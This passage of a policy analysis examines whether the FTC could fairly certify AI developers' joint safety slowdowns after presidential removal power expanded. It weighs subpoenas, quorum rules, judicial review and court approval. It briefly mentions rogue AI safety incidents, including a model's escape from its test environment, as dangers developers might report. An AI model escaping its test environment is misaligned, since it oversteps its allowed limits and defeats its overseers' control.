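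Trump first nominated David MacNeil, chief executive of the car accessories maker WeatherTech, to one of the empty seats, but withdrew the nomination in November 2026. Appel (2026) reported on November 10, in *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*, that Trump had instead chosen Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work. Mufarrige had a Senate hearing on December 1. Godoy (2026) notes in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* that he would be the third Republican, the most the party limit allows.

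A third Republican would change how the Commission votes, even without an opposition member. With two commissioners, either can block a decision, because a tie is not a majority. If Meador thought a certificate was a favor to a company close to the White House, he could stop it by voting against it. If Mufarrige joined the Commission, he and the other commissioner could outvote Meador.

The administration is hurrying because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. If the Senate does not confirm Mufarrige before the current session ends, his nomination normally lapses, and Trump would have to resubmit it to a Democratic Senate.

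That Senate could refuse to confirm any Republican until the president also nominates a Democrat. Senate Democrats have already tried this with nominees to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), but they were in the minority. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) lists their demands. In April 2025, Senator Jacky Rosen wanted the Senate to consider a Republican nominee only alongside a Democratic one. In November 2026, Senator Ed Markey said senators should not confirm another Republican, Danielle Thumann Severs, unless they also confirmed the FCC's last remaining Democrat for a new term and filled the vacant Democratic seat. The committee sent Severs's nomination to the full Senate anyway (Mollenkamp, *FCC pick advanced by Senate Commerce after Democratic boycott*, 2026).

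A Democratic Senate majority could decline to hold the confirmation vote, so it would not need a boycott. But Trump could respond by nominating nobody, or he could accept a Democratic commissioner in exchange for Mufarrige's confirmation and then dismiss the Democrat.

Democrats will be able to do more through ordinary congressional work. Committees can call Ferguson to testify, demand the FTC's internal documents and ask why it treated one AI company differently from another. Congress can also attach conditions to the agency's budget, although the president can veto the spending bill. Congress can't restore removal protection by statute.

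### Media Matters and the advertising companies

Some of the FTC's conduct has favored the president's allies without any known instruction from the White House. In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, reported that Elon Musk's company X had shown major companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Several advertisers left, and X sued Media Matters. In May 2025, while Musk was working for the administration, the FTC sent Media Matters a broad demand for documents. The agency said it was investigating whether advertisers and the groups that advise them had illegally agreed to boycott certain websites, and it also sent demands to other organizations.

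Media Matters asked a federal court to block the demand. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked it on August 15, 2025, finding that the group was likely to prove that the FTC had retaliated against it for its journalism. She relied partly on hostile remarks that Ferguson and people he later hired had made about the group. She also found that the demand had already made Media Matters more cautious about what it published. In October an appeals panel refused to suspend her order while the FTC appealed.

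These rulings were preliminary and did not settle the FTC's motive. An agreement between competing advertisers to boycott a website can also violate antitrust law. But judges rarely find that an antitrust agency was probably punishing a critic. This finding concerned a commission whose minority members the president had already dismissed, so no commissioner from the other party could read the file and object.

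The FTC's concern about boycotts also shaped a merger decision. In June 2025 it allowed Omnicom to buy Interpublic, another large advertising company, on the condition that the combined business would not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. Ferguson defended the condition as a way to prevent collusion. Critics thought the agency was using the merger review to protect conservative media from losing advertisers.

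As a certifier, the FTC could ask for similar concessions. AI developers might apply for permission to delay a dangerous model and learn that the Commission would view their application more favorably if they also changed how their chatbots discuss politics. The proposed policy statement of July 2026 already treats hidden ideological steering as a possible violation, so the FTC could describe such a request as ordinary enforcement.

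Media Matters had an advantage over a rejected applicant because it was resisting a demand and could cite public insults as evidence of the motive behind that demand. A rejected developer would have to show that the FTC would have approved its application but for a political grudge. That would be very hard if the commissioners kept their opinions to themselves and gave a plausible reason for the rejection, such as the risk to competition.

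### The investigation of the AI developers

The FTC was already studying AI companies before it began its current investigation. In September 2025 it used Section 6(b) to ask seven companies how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The inquiry covered companies whose leaders had supported the president, including Meta and Musk's xAI, as well as OpenAI and Google's parent company.

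CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC's investigation of safety incidents began in the summer of 2026. According to Walker, it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. The FTC is therefore unlikely to have opened it to punish Anthropic for requesting an antitrust waiver, because Amodei did not publish that request until September.

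The FTC's later steps were faster and more public. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. It requested material including records of security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

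On October 26, the day Anthropic began presenting its planned share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic had warned in its filing for the sale that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm the warning. The evidence for that is mixed. An FTC spokesperson named only Anthropic but said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena. The incidents were also serious enough to interest a consumer protection agency under any president.

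Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation extends to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Developers who wanted to prove that a model was dangerous enough to justify a joint delay would probably rely on an outside evaluator, and METR is one of the best known. As certifier, the Commission could then be weighing evidence from an organization it was also investigating.

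If Congress made the FTC the certifier now, the same commissioners would decide whether to sue OpenAI and Anthropic and whether to let them slow down together. The companies might accept a harsh settlement in the consumer protection case to improve their chances of getting a certificate. They might also drop a request for a pause if it required them to describe dangers, such as a model's escape from its test environment, that the FTC could quote against them in a lawsuit.

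Mufarrige's bureau is responsible for consumer protection cases, so as a commissioner he could vote on applications from companies that his own staff had been investigating a few months earlier.

The overlap has some benefits. The FTC already reviews mergers by companies it is investigating for something else, and few people think this alone makes the reviews unfair. Its staff will also learn more about AI safety incidents from the subpoenas than from an application written by the companies' lawyers. Congress would lose that knowledge if it gave the job to an agency with no enforcement work.

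### Ferguson's second job

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead the force, with Ferguson as a member, and that it would report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. But Curi describes Ferguson as a co-chair. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) says that the force has no budget or authority from Congress and that one of its leaders is investigating companies the force is supposed to work with.

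Within a week the force had responded to an incident involving Anthropic, whose use of government systems the administration called "fraudulent." It announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and fix the cause. The FTC sent its subpoenas a few days later. The force may not have ordered them, since the FTC had said in September that demands were coming. But Ferguson was helping direct the White House's response to Anthropic while running a formally separate law enforcement investigation of the same company.

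Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the task force has 120 days to produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibilities, which makes the report due around the start of February 2027. Ferguson would then have helped write the president's policy on AI risk before judging, as a certifier, whether a particular risk justified a slowdown. Now that he shares responsibility for the policy, his remark in September that the president sets AI policy is harder to read as a modest statement about the FTC's limits.

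### Lawsuits against large technology companies

The best evidence that the FTC still makes its own decisions comes from its cases against powerful companies. In April 2025, less than a month after the removals, it took Meta to trial, seeking to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It did so even though Meta had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lobbied the White House for a settlement. The FTC lost in November 2025 and appealed two months later.

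The agency also continued a case, filed in 2023 by Lina Khan's Commission, that accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for customer refunds. In February 2025 Ferguson kept the Biden administration's strict merger guidelines, which disappointed many business groups. Godoy adds that the FTC has since sued Uber, Live Nation and Dollar General over alleged deceptive practices, and has asked Walmart and others about charging customers different prices based on their personal data.

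This record shows that large companies cannot always avoid FTC action by pleasing the president, contrary to the simplest version of the critics' account. A developer applying for a certificate could not assume that a donation and a visit to the White House would be enough to get one.

The cases are weaker evidence of what happens when the president and the commissioners disagree. Trump's first administration filed the original Meta case, and many of his supporters dislike large technology companies, so the FTC was not defying him by continuing it. To show independence, the Commission would have to reach a decision the president had openly opposed, and its members would then have to keep their jobs. There has been no well-known example since March 2025. That could mean the commissioners do what the president wants, or that he appointed people who agree with him and has had no reason to intervene.

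An application for a joint slowdown could be the first test of the FTC's independence from the president. Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI and Ferguson distrusts the companies' request for an exemption, so a refusal would fit both men's views and would not show whether the president had influenced the decision. An approval would be stronger evidence of independence if Trump had spoken against it than if he had changed his mind first.

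### The Justice Department's settlement with HPE

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the main alternative to the FTC, has faced a more specific accusation of political interference. In January 2025 it sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of wireless networking equipment, for $14 billion. In June, shortly before the trial, it settled and allowed the purchase on the condition that HPE sell a small wireless business and license some of Juniper's software. The department then dismissed two deputies of Gail Slater, the head of the division. One of them, Roger Alford, said publicly that senior officials had overruled the division after HPE hired lobbyists with close ties to the administration. The department denied this and defended the settlement as good for competition and national security. Alford had lost his job over the dispute,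 but he had also seen it from the inside. Nobody has made an equally detailed accusation about an FTC merger decision. A 1974 law, the Tunney Act, requires courts to review the Justice Department's civil antitrust settlements, and several state attorneys general used the review of this one to ask how the deal had come about. The act does not cover the FTC, which can settle a case by its own order. A lobbyist seeking a favor from the FTC would have to persuade two commissioners instead of one senior official, but might face fewer questions afterwards.

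## Safeguards that do not depend on protection from removal

Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing FTC commissioners, but it can limit what the threat of dismissal achieves. A White House that controlled the Commission could have it approve a favored company's agreement, refuse a disfavored company's, or revoke a certificate as punishment. Few safeguards work against all three abuses. The delays below are rough estimates for an urgent application.

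| Safeguard | Abuse it limits most | Added delay | Legal risk after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow criteria and written findings | Refusal of a disfavored company | Days or weeks | Low |
| Publication and comment | Approval of a favored company | Two weeks to two months | Low |
| Judicial review | Refusal and punitive revocation | Months, unless Congress sets a deadline | Low |
| Approval by a federal court | All three | Two months or more | Moderate, for reasons unrelated to removal |
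| Consent of both the FTC and the Justice Department | None reliably | Weeks | Low |
| Automatic expiry | Approval of a favored company | None until renewal | Low |
| Private suits for actual damages | Approval of a favored company | None | Low |
| Participation by both parties | Approval of a favored company | Possibly indefinite | Uncertain |

### Criteria the commissioners must apply

If Congress let the FTC approve any agreement "in the public interest," the commissioners could justify almost any decision. A narrower law would list the dangers that qualify and require written findings, such as that a recognized test had shown the danger, that a shorter or looser restriction would not be enough, and that developers outside the agreement remained free to compete.

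Much would depend on whether the FTC "may" or "shall" approve a qualifying agreement. With "may", the commissioners can refuse an agreement that meets every condition, while with "shall" they can refuse only if they name a condition that the applicants failed.

Narrow criteria would also reduce the nondelegation risk that Justice Gorsuch's opinion raised. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Clarifies Presidential Removal Authority* (2026) also expects challenges under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to show clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. A detailed statute would supply that authorization. However, the FTC could not issue a certificate on the basis of a danger that Congress had not listed until Congress amended the law.

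Even with criteria, commissioners must still judge the facts, and they can call the same test alarming to justify approving an agreement or unconvincing to justify refusing it. Written findings help mainly when someone outside the Commission can check them.

### Publication without revealing the weakness

The notices that companies would file under S. 5105 would stay secret. A certifier could disclose more without helping an attacker by publishing the participants, the dates, the general type of danger and the activity the companies would restrict, while keeping the test results in a confidential annex. Customers and smaller rivals could then comment on the harm to competition. They could not judge whether the danger was real without the test results, so Congress might let a few outside experts with security clearances read the annex and file their own assessments.

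The Tunney Act normally allows 60 days for public comment on a Justice Department settlement. Two weeks would be more realistic for an urgent pause.

Another part of that act would help guard against favoritism. A company that settles must disclose its contacts with government officials about the settlement, except conversations its lawyers in the case hold alone with the Justice Department. Congress could impose the same duty on applicants for a certificate and drop the exception. Because the duty would fall on the companies, a president would have little basis for claiming executive privilege. The disclosures would reveal a lobbyist's visit to the White House, but not a call from the White House to a commissioner.

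### Judicial review, and who could ask for it

To sue in federal court, a challenger needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. An applicant refused a certificate or a company that lost one would have standing. The court would ask whether the FTC had followed the statute, considered the evidence and explained its decision rationally.

Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have interpreted statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A judge could therefore reject the attorney general's definition of a "serious danger," even though Executive Order 14215 binds the commissioners to it.

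Challenges to an approval would be harder to bring. A subscriber who lost the right to sue over higher prices would probably have standing, as would a state that buys AI services. A group that merely disliked the slowdown would not. Smaller developers might have standing in some cases but little reason to sue, since a pause by the leading developers gives them time to catch up. Congress could invite customers and states to object, but it cannot waive the requirement that a challenger show an injury.

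Courts normally look only at an agency's own record and rarely question whether its stated reason is the real one. The Supreme Court did so in 2019, when it rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. A developer whose agreement the FTC refused to certify would therefore do better to argue that the agency's stated reasons are inadequate than that they conceal its real motives.

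Even a successful challenger may gain little, because a court that finds a fault usually sends the case back to the agency, which can reach the same result with a better justification. Ordinary court review can also take a year. Congress could set a deadline for the court and let it order the FTC to issue a certificate when the record supports no other result.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for federal agencies, already gives some protection against punitive revocation. It treats certificates and statutory exemptions as licenses, and an agency must usually give a license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it starts to withdraw the license. But the act makes an exception when public safety requires faster action, and an AI certifier could invoke safety in nearly every case. A stronger rule would require the FTC to prove a violation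 to a judge before revoking a certificate, while allowing it to suspend one for a few days in an emergency.

### Approval by a federal court

Congress could go further and let a federal judge make the decision, since the president can dismiss FTC commissioners but not judges. The FTC would investigate and recommend whether to issue a certificate, but no certificate would take effect until the court approved it.

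The Tunney Act offers half a century of evidence on how carefully courts do similar work. Congress passed it after a scandal over the Nixon White House's involvement in antitrust cases against the conglomerate ITT. The Act requires the Justice Department to publish proposed antitrust settlements and explain their effect on competition. A judge must then decide whether each settlement is in the public interest.

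Judges have nearly always approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlements. Harold Greene was an exception in 1982, when he demanded changes before approving the breakup of AT&T. In 1995 Stanley Sporkin refused to approve a settlement with Microsoft, but an appeals court reversed him because he had looked beyond the claims the department had brought. In 2004 Congress told courts to consider a longer list of factors but left hearings optional. Richard Leon took the unusual step of hearing witnesses about the pharmacy chain CVS's purchase of the insurer Aetna. He approved the settlement in September 2019, more than nine months after the companies had merged. HPE likewise completed its purchase of Juniper within days of its 2025 settlement, before the court had reviewed the settlement.

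A court could probably do more with a certificate than this discouraging record suggests. In a Tunney Act case, the judge reviews a settlement of a lawsuit that the government chose to bring, and cannot force the government to bring a better case. A judge asked for an exemption could refuse, and the companies could not start their pause until the judge granted one. Judges would still be tempted to accept the FTC's view of a technical danger, so Congress could require the court to make its own findings with the help of an independent expert.

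The Tunney Act also has a gap that Congress should not copy. It covers settlements but not decisions to drop a case. If applications could reach the court only with the FTC's support, no judge would review a politically motivated refusal. Applicants would need a right to go to court themselves when the FTC recommended against them or missed its deadline.

The main legal risk comes from the limits on courts, not from *Slaughter*. Federal judges decide disputes between opposing sides. In the 1790s several Supreme Court justices objected to a law that made judges assess veterans' pension claims for the secretary of war to review. An application that the FTC supported might have no opponent. Judges do grant some one-sided requests, such as search warrants, but an approval would be safer if customers and states could oppose it in court.

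### Two agencies under one president

Requiring both the FTC and the Justice Department to approve each agreement would add no protection if both followed the same instruction from the White House. Suppose each agency would wrongly approve one in five bad agreements. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). If both followed the same instruction, they would approve 20%, as many as either agency would alone.

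The requirement would also make refusals easier. If each agency wrongly refused one in five good agreements, and their mistakes were again unrelated, together they would block 36% of good agreements (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). A president who wanted to stop a disfavored company would need only one agency's help.

A second agency would still add more lawyers and economists, some of whom might object in public. Felstead describes a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would have let either agency seek an injunction instead of requiring both to approve. That would be faster, but both agencies would still answer to the president.

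The president cannot remove state attorneys general. Congress could leave them free to seek an injunction against a certified agreement, although developers would then have less certainty. Giving the states a veto over the certificate would be legally riskier. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court objected to a gun law partly because it gave the execution of federal law to state officials whom the president could not control.

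### Expiry dates and private damages

A certificate that ends on a fixed date limits the harm from a corrupt approval. The companies would have to apply again with fresh evidence, and a new president or a new Commission might decide differently. But each renewal would give the White House another chance to demand a favor. A fixed end date therefore works better for a short pause that needs no renewal than for a testing program that runs for years.

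Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a license for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. Congress would have to override that rule in the certification law. Otherwise, a friendly Commission could extend a pause past its expiry date by never ruling on the renewal.

Congress could also leave customers a claim for their actual losses. The joint research act already limits damages in this way for the ventures it covers. In the earlier fictional example of a 90-day delay, the three developers would owe subscribers $60 million instead of $180 million. A certificate would protect them from treble damages and an order to stop, but they would still owe compensation for the harm the delay caused.

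This safeguard does not depend on an honest official, because a customer could sue regardless of what the White House wanted. It adds no delay and raises no serious constitutional question. Developers would object that they were paying for a benefit to everyone, and some might decline to pause. But a pause saves them money on training, and the prospect of damages would discourage them from using safety as an excuse to raise prices. The safeguard would not help a company that the FTC had wrongly refused to certify.

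### A rule that both parties take part

Congress could make certificates valid only if commissioners from two parties take part. Bednar and Phillips (2026), in *Commission Quorums*, studied 76 federal commissions and found that almost half had no quorum or voting rules in their statutes. They propose a general default quorum of a majority of all seats, including vacant ones. Under that rule, the FTC would need three members, so its current two could not issue certificates.

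That default would not require a second party. For a commission with a party limit, Bednar and Phillips suggest also requiring that its current membership include "at least two members from different political parties." This condition applies to members in office rather than members present, because otherwise the minority could block every vote by staying away. But their sample text also sets the quorum at three members, so if only two Republicans and one Democrat were in office, the Democrat could still prevent a vote by not attending.

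The quorum rule would restore a minority member's access to the files, but the majority could still outvote that member. A stricter rule would require at least one vote from each party. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could achieve much the same result by requiring a supermajority. On a Commission split three to two, for example, a four-vote rule would give the minority a veto over approvals. Neither rule would help a disfavored company, because the majority could refuse its application without the minority's votes.

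After the ruling, Phillips argued in The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies* that a two-party quorum would survive because it protects nobody's job. The president could dismiss the only Democrat at any time, but the agency would then have to wait for the Senate to confirm a replacement, which Phillips calls a "speed-bump."

The constitutional doubts about the party limit also apply to this rule. Sharfman and Morgan argued before the ruling, in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party*, that if Congress cannot limit removals, it cannot limit appointments by party either. The Justice Department took a similar view of party limits under the first President Bush but revised it under President Clinton.

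*Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism* (Krotoszynski, Hodge and Wintermyer, 2015) argues that Congress created a serious constitutional problem when it combined party limits with fixed terms and removal protection, because the combination insulated officials too much. *Slaughter* ended the removal protection, so that argument is now weaker. The paper also recounts the Bush-era objection that Senate confirmation is the only check the Constitution allows Congress on the appointment of senior officers. That objection applies less directly to a quorum rule, which lets the president appoint anyone the Senate will accept but withholds one power from the commission until it has members from both parties.

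The quorum rule has a fair chance of surviving, but a rule that requires a vote from each party has a much smaller one. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court relied on Alexander Hamilton's argument that executive power should not be subject "to the control and co-operation of others." A commissioner from the other party whose vote the president needed would have that kind of control. Supporters could argue that Congress may attach conditions to the certification power because it need not create that power at all. But Congress could have said the same about the legislative veto, which let one house cancel certain executive decisions, and the Court struck that down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

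Congress should also plan for the possibility that the Court strikes down the two-party rule. If the Court struck out only that rule, as it did with removal protection in *Slaughter*, the president would keep the certification power without that limit. Congress could prevent this by writing the statute so that the certification power ends if a court strikes down the rule.

Congress would have some bargaining power, because a president who wanted the FTC to have this new authority would need Congress to pass a bill. Phillips recommends using the same kind of bargaining power with the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill that would give new powers to two other commissions. A president who opposed any AI slowdown would have no reason to bargain.

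### The Federal Election Commission without a quorum

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) shows how such a rule can leave an agency unable to act. It has six seats, no more than three for one party, and needs four votes for its main decisions. A Republican commissioner resigned in January 2025, and Trump dismissed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, in February. The agency lost its quorum when another Republican left that spring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most FEC work on pause without a quorum*. Without the dismissal, it would still have had four members at least until October, when another seat fell vacant.

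NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* reports that from May 1, 2025, the FEC could no longer open investigations, issue fines, write rules or give formal legal guidance. Formal guidance is the closest of these to certification, because it tells people in advance what they may lawfully do. Two of the FEC's lawyers, Contino and Ward (2026), told a federal court in January 2026 that no one had authority to approve defending the agency on the merits. An AI certifier in the same position could not defend the certificates it had already issued.

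Trump nominated nobody to the FEC for more than nine months, then chose two Republicans in February 2026. In a letter published in *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners* (Office of Senator Padilla), Democratic senators complained that he had ignored the Democratic candidate their leader had proposed. By April the FEC's chair had stopped insisting on a full commission. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, Broussard (2026) wrote that six members would be best, "but we'll take four."

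The Senate Rules Committee finally approved both FEC nominees on December 1, 2026, by a party-line vote. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that more than 300 cases were waiting and nearly a third were close to the five-year limit for bringing them.

The FEC's quorum rule did not force the president to fill its seats quickly. A president who disliked campaign finance enforcement might have welcomed the delay, and one who opposed an AI slowdown could block every application by leaving the Democratic seats empty. Opponents of an antitrust exemption might like that result, since ordinary antitrust law would still apply, but developers facing an urgent danger would not.

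Bednar and Phillips suggest letting people whose cases are stuck go directly to a federal court when a commission loses its quorum. For an AI certifier with a two-party rule, the president would then have to choose between filling the seats and letting a judge decide.

### The Federal Reserve and specialized courts

Congress could avoid the problem by giving the decision to officials whom the president still cannot freely dismiss. The Federal Reserve's governors are the obvious candidates, and they already make similar decisions about bank mergers. Federal banking law lets them approve some mergers that would harm competition if the benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm. Opponents then usually have about 30 days to bring an antitrust case, after which most such claims are barred.

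The Supreme Court's exception for the Federal Reserve's governors rests on the history of central banking. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, the Pacific Legal Foundation, which supports stronger presidential control, describes the Court as treating the Federal Reserve as "a thoroughly unique entity." Unlike bank mergers, decisions about training AI models have no connection to banking, so a court could hold that the exception does not cover them. The Federal Reserve also has no special knowledge of dangerous models, and the new task would give presidents another reason to attack its independence.

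A specialized court like the Tax Court would fit somewhat better. Its judges serve 15-year terms and decide disputes between taxpayers and the government. A similar tribunal could decide disputes between developers and the FTC. The majority in *Slaughter* left the status of such courts open, but Justice Sotomayor asked how they could be exempt from its reasoning, since the Court's precedents treat decisions by executive tribunals as executive power. An ordinary federal court would avoid that uncertainty.

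### A refusal under the two strongest designs

The two strongest designs are an FTC decision under mandatory criteria with fast judicial review, and approval by a federal court that applicants can petition without the FTC's support. Suppose the three fictional developers apply for their 90-day delay and the president has publicly opposed any slowdown. The law covers AI that can improve itself "without human direction." The attorney general has declared that this phrase excludes models needing even a little supervision, and the FTC refuses the application on day 30.

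With judicial review, the developers sue at once and the court rules on day 90. The court interprets the law for itself, rejects the attorney general's reading and sends the application back to the FTC. On day 120 the FTC refuses again, this time finding that the developers could share their test results and then each decide alone whether to wait. That finding will be harder for the court to overturn, because it is a judgment about facts and the FTC has some evidence for it. The court rules again on day 180, and the developers may still not have a certificate.

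If a court decides whether to approve an agreement, the FTC's refusal on day 30 is only a recommendation. The FTC must present all its objections at a single hearing, where a court-appointed expert reports on the models and a state attorney general speaks for customers. If the judge approves the delay on day 90, it runs from day 91 to day 180 unless an appeals court suspends it. If the FTC was right that a looser arrangement would work, the judge can also refuse approval, and the developers will have a decision from someone the president could not dismiss.

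The FTC's opposition also gives the judge a real dispute to decide, which reduces the constitutional risk. That risk is greater when the FTC supports a favored company, so the states' right to object matters most then.

Both timetables depend on courts working much faster than usual, and neither would let the developers coordinate their delay in the first three months.
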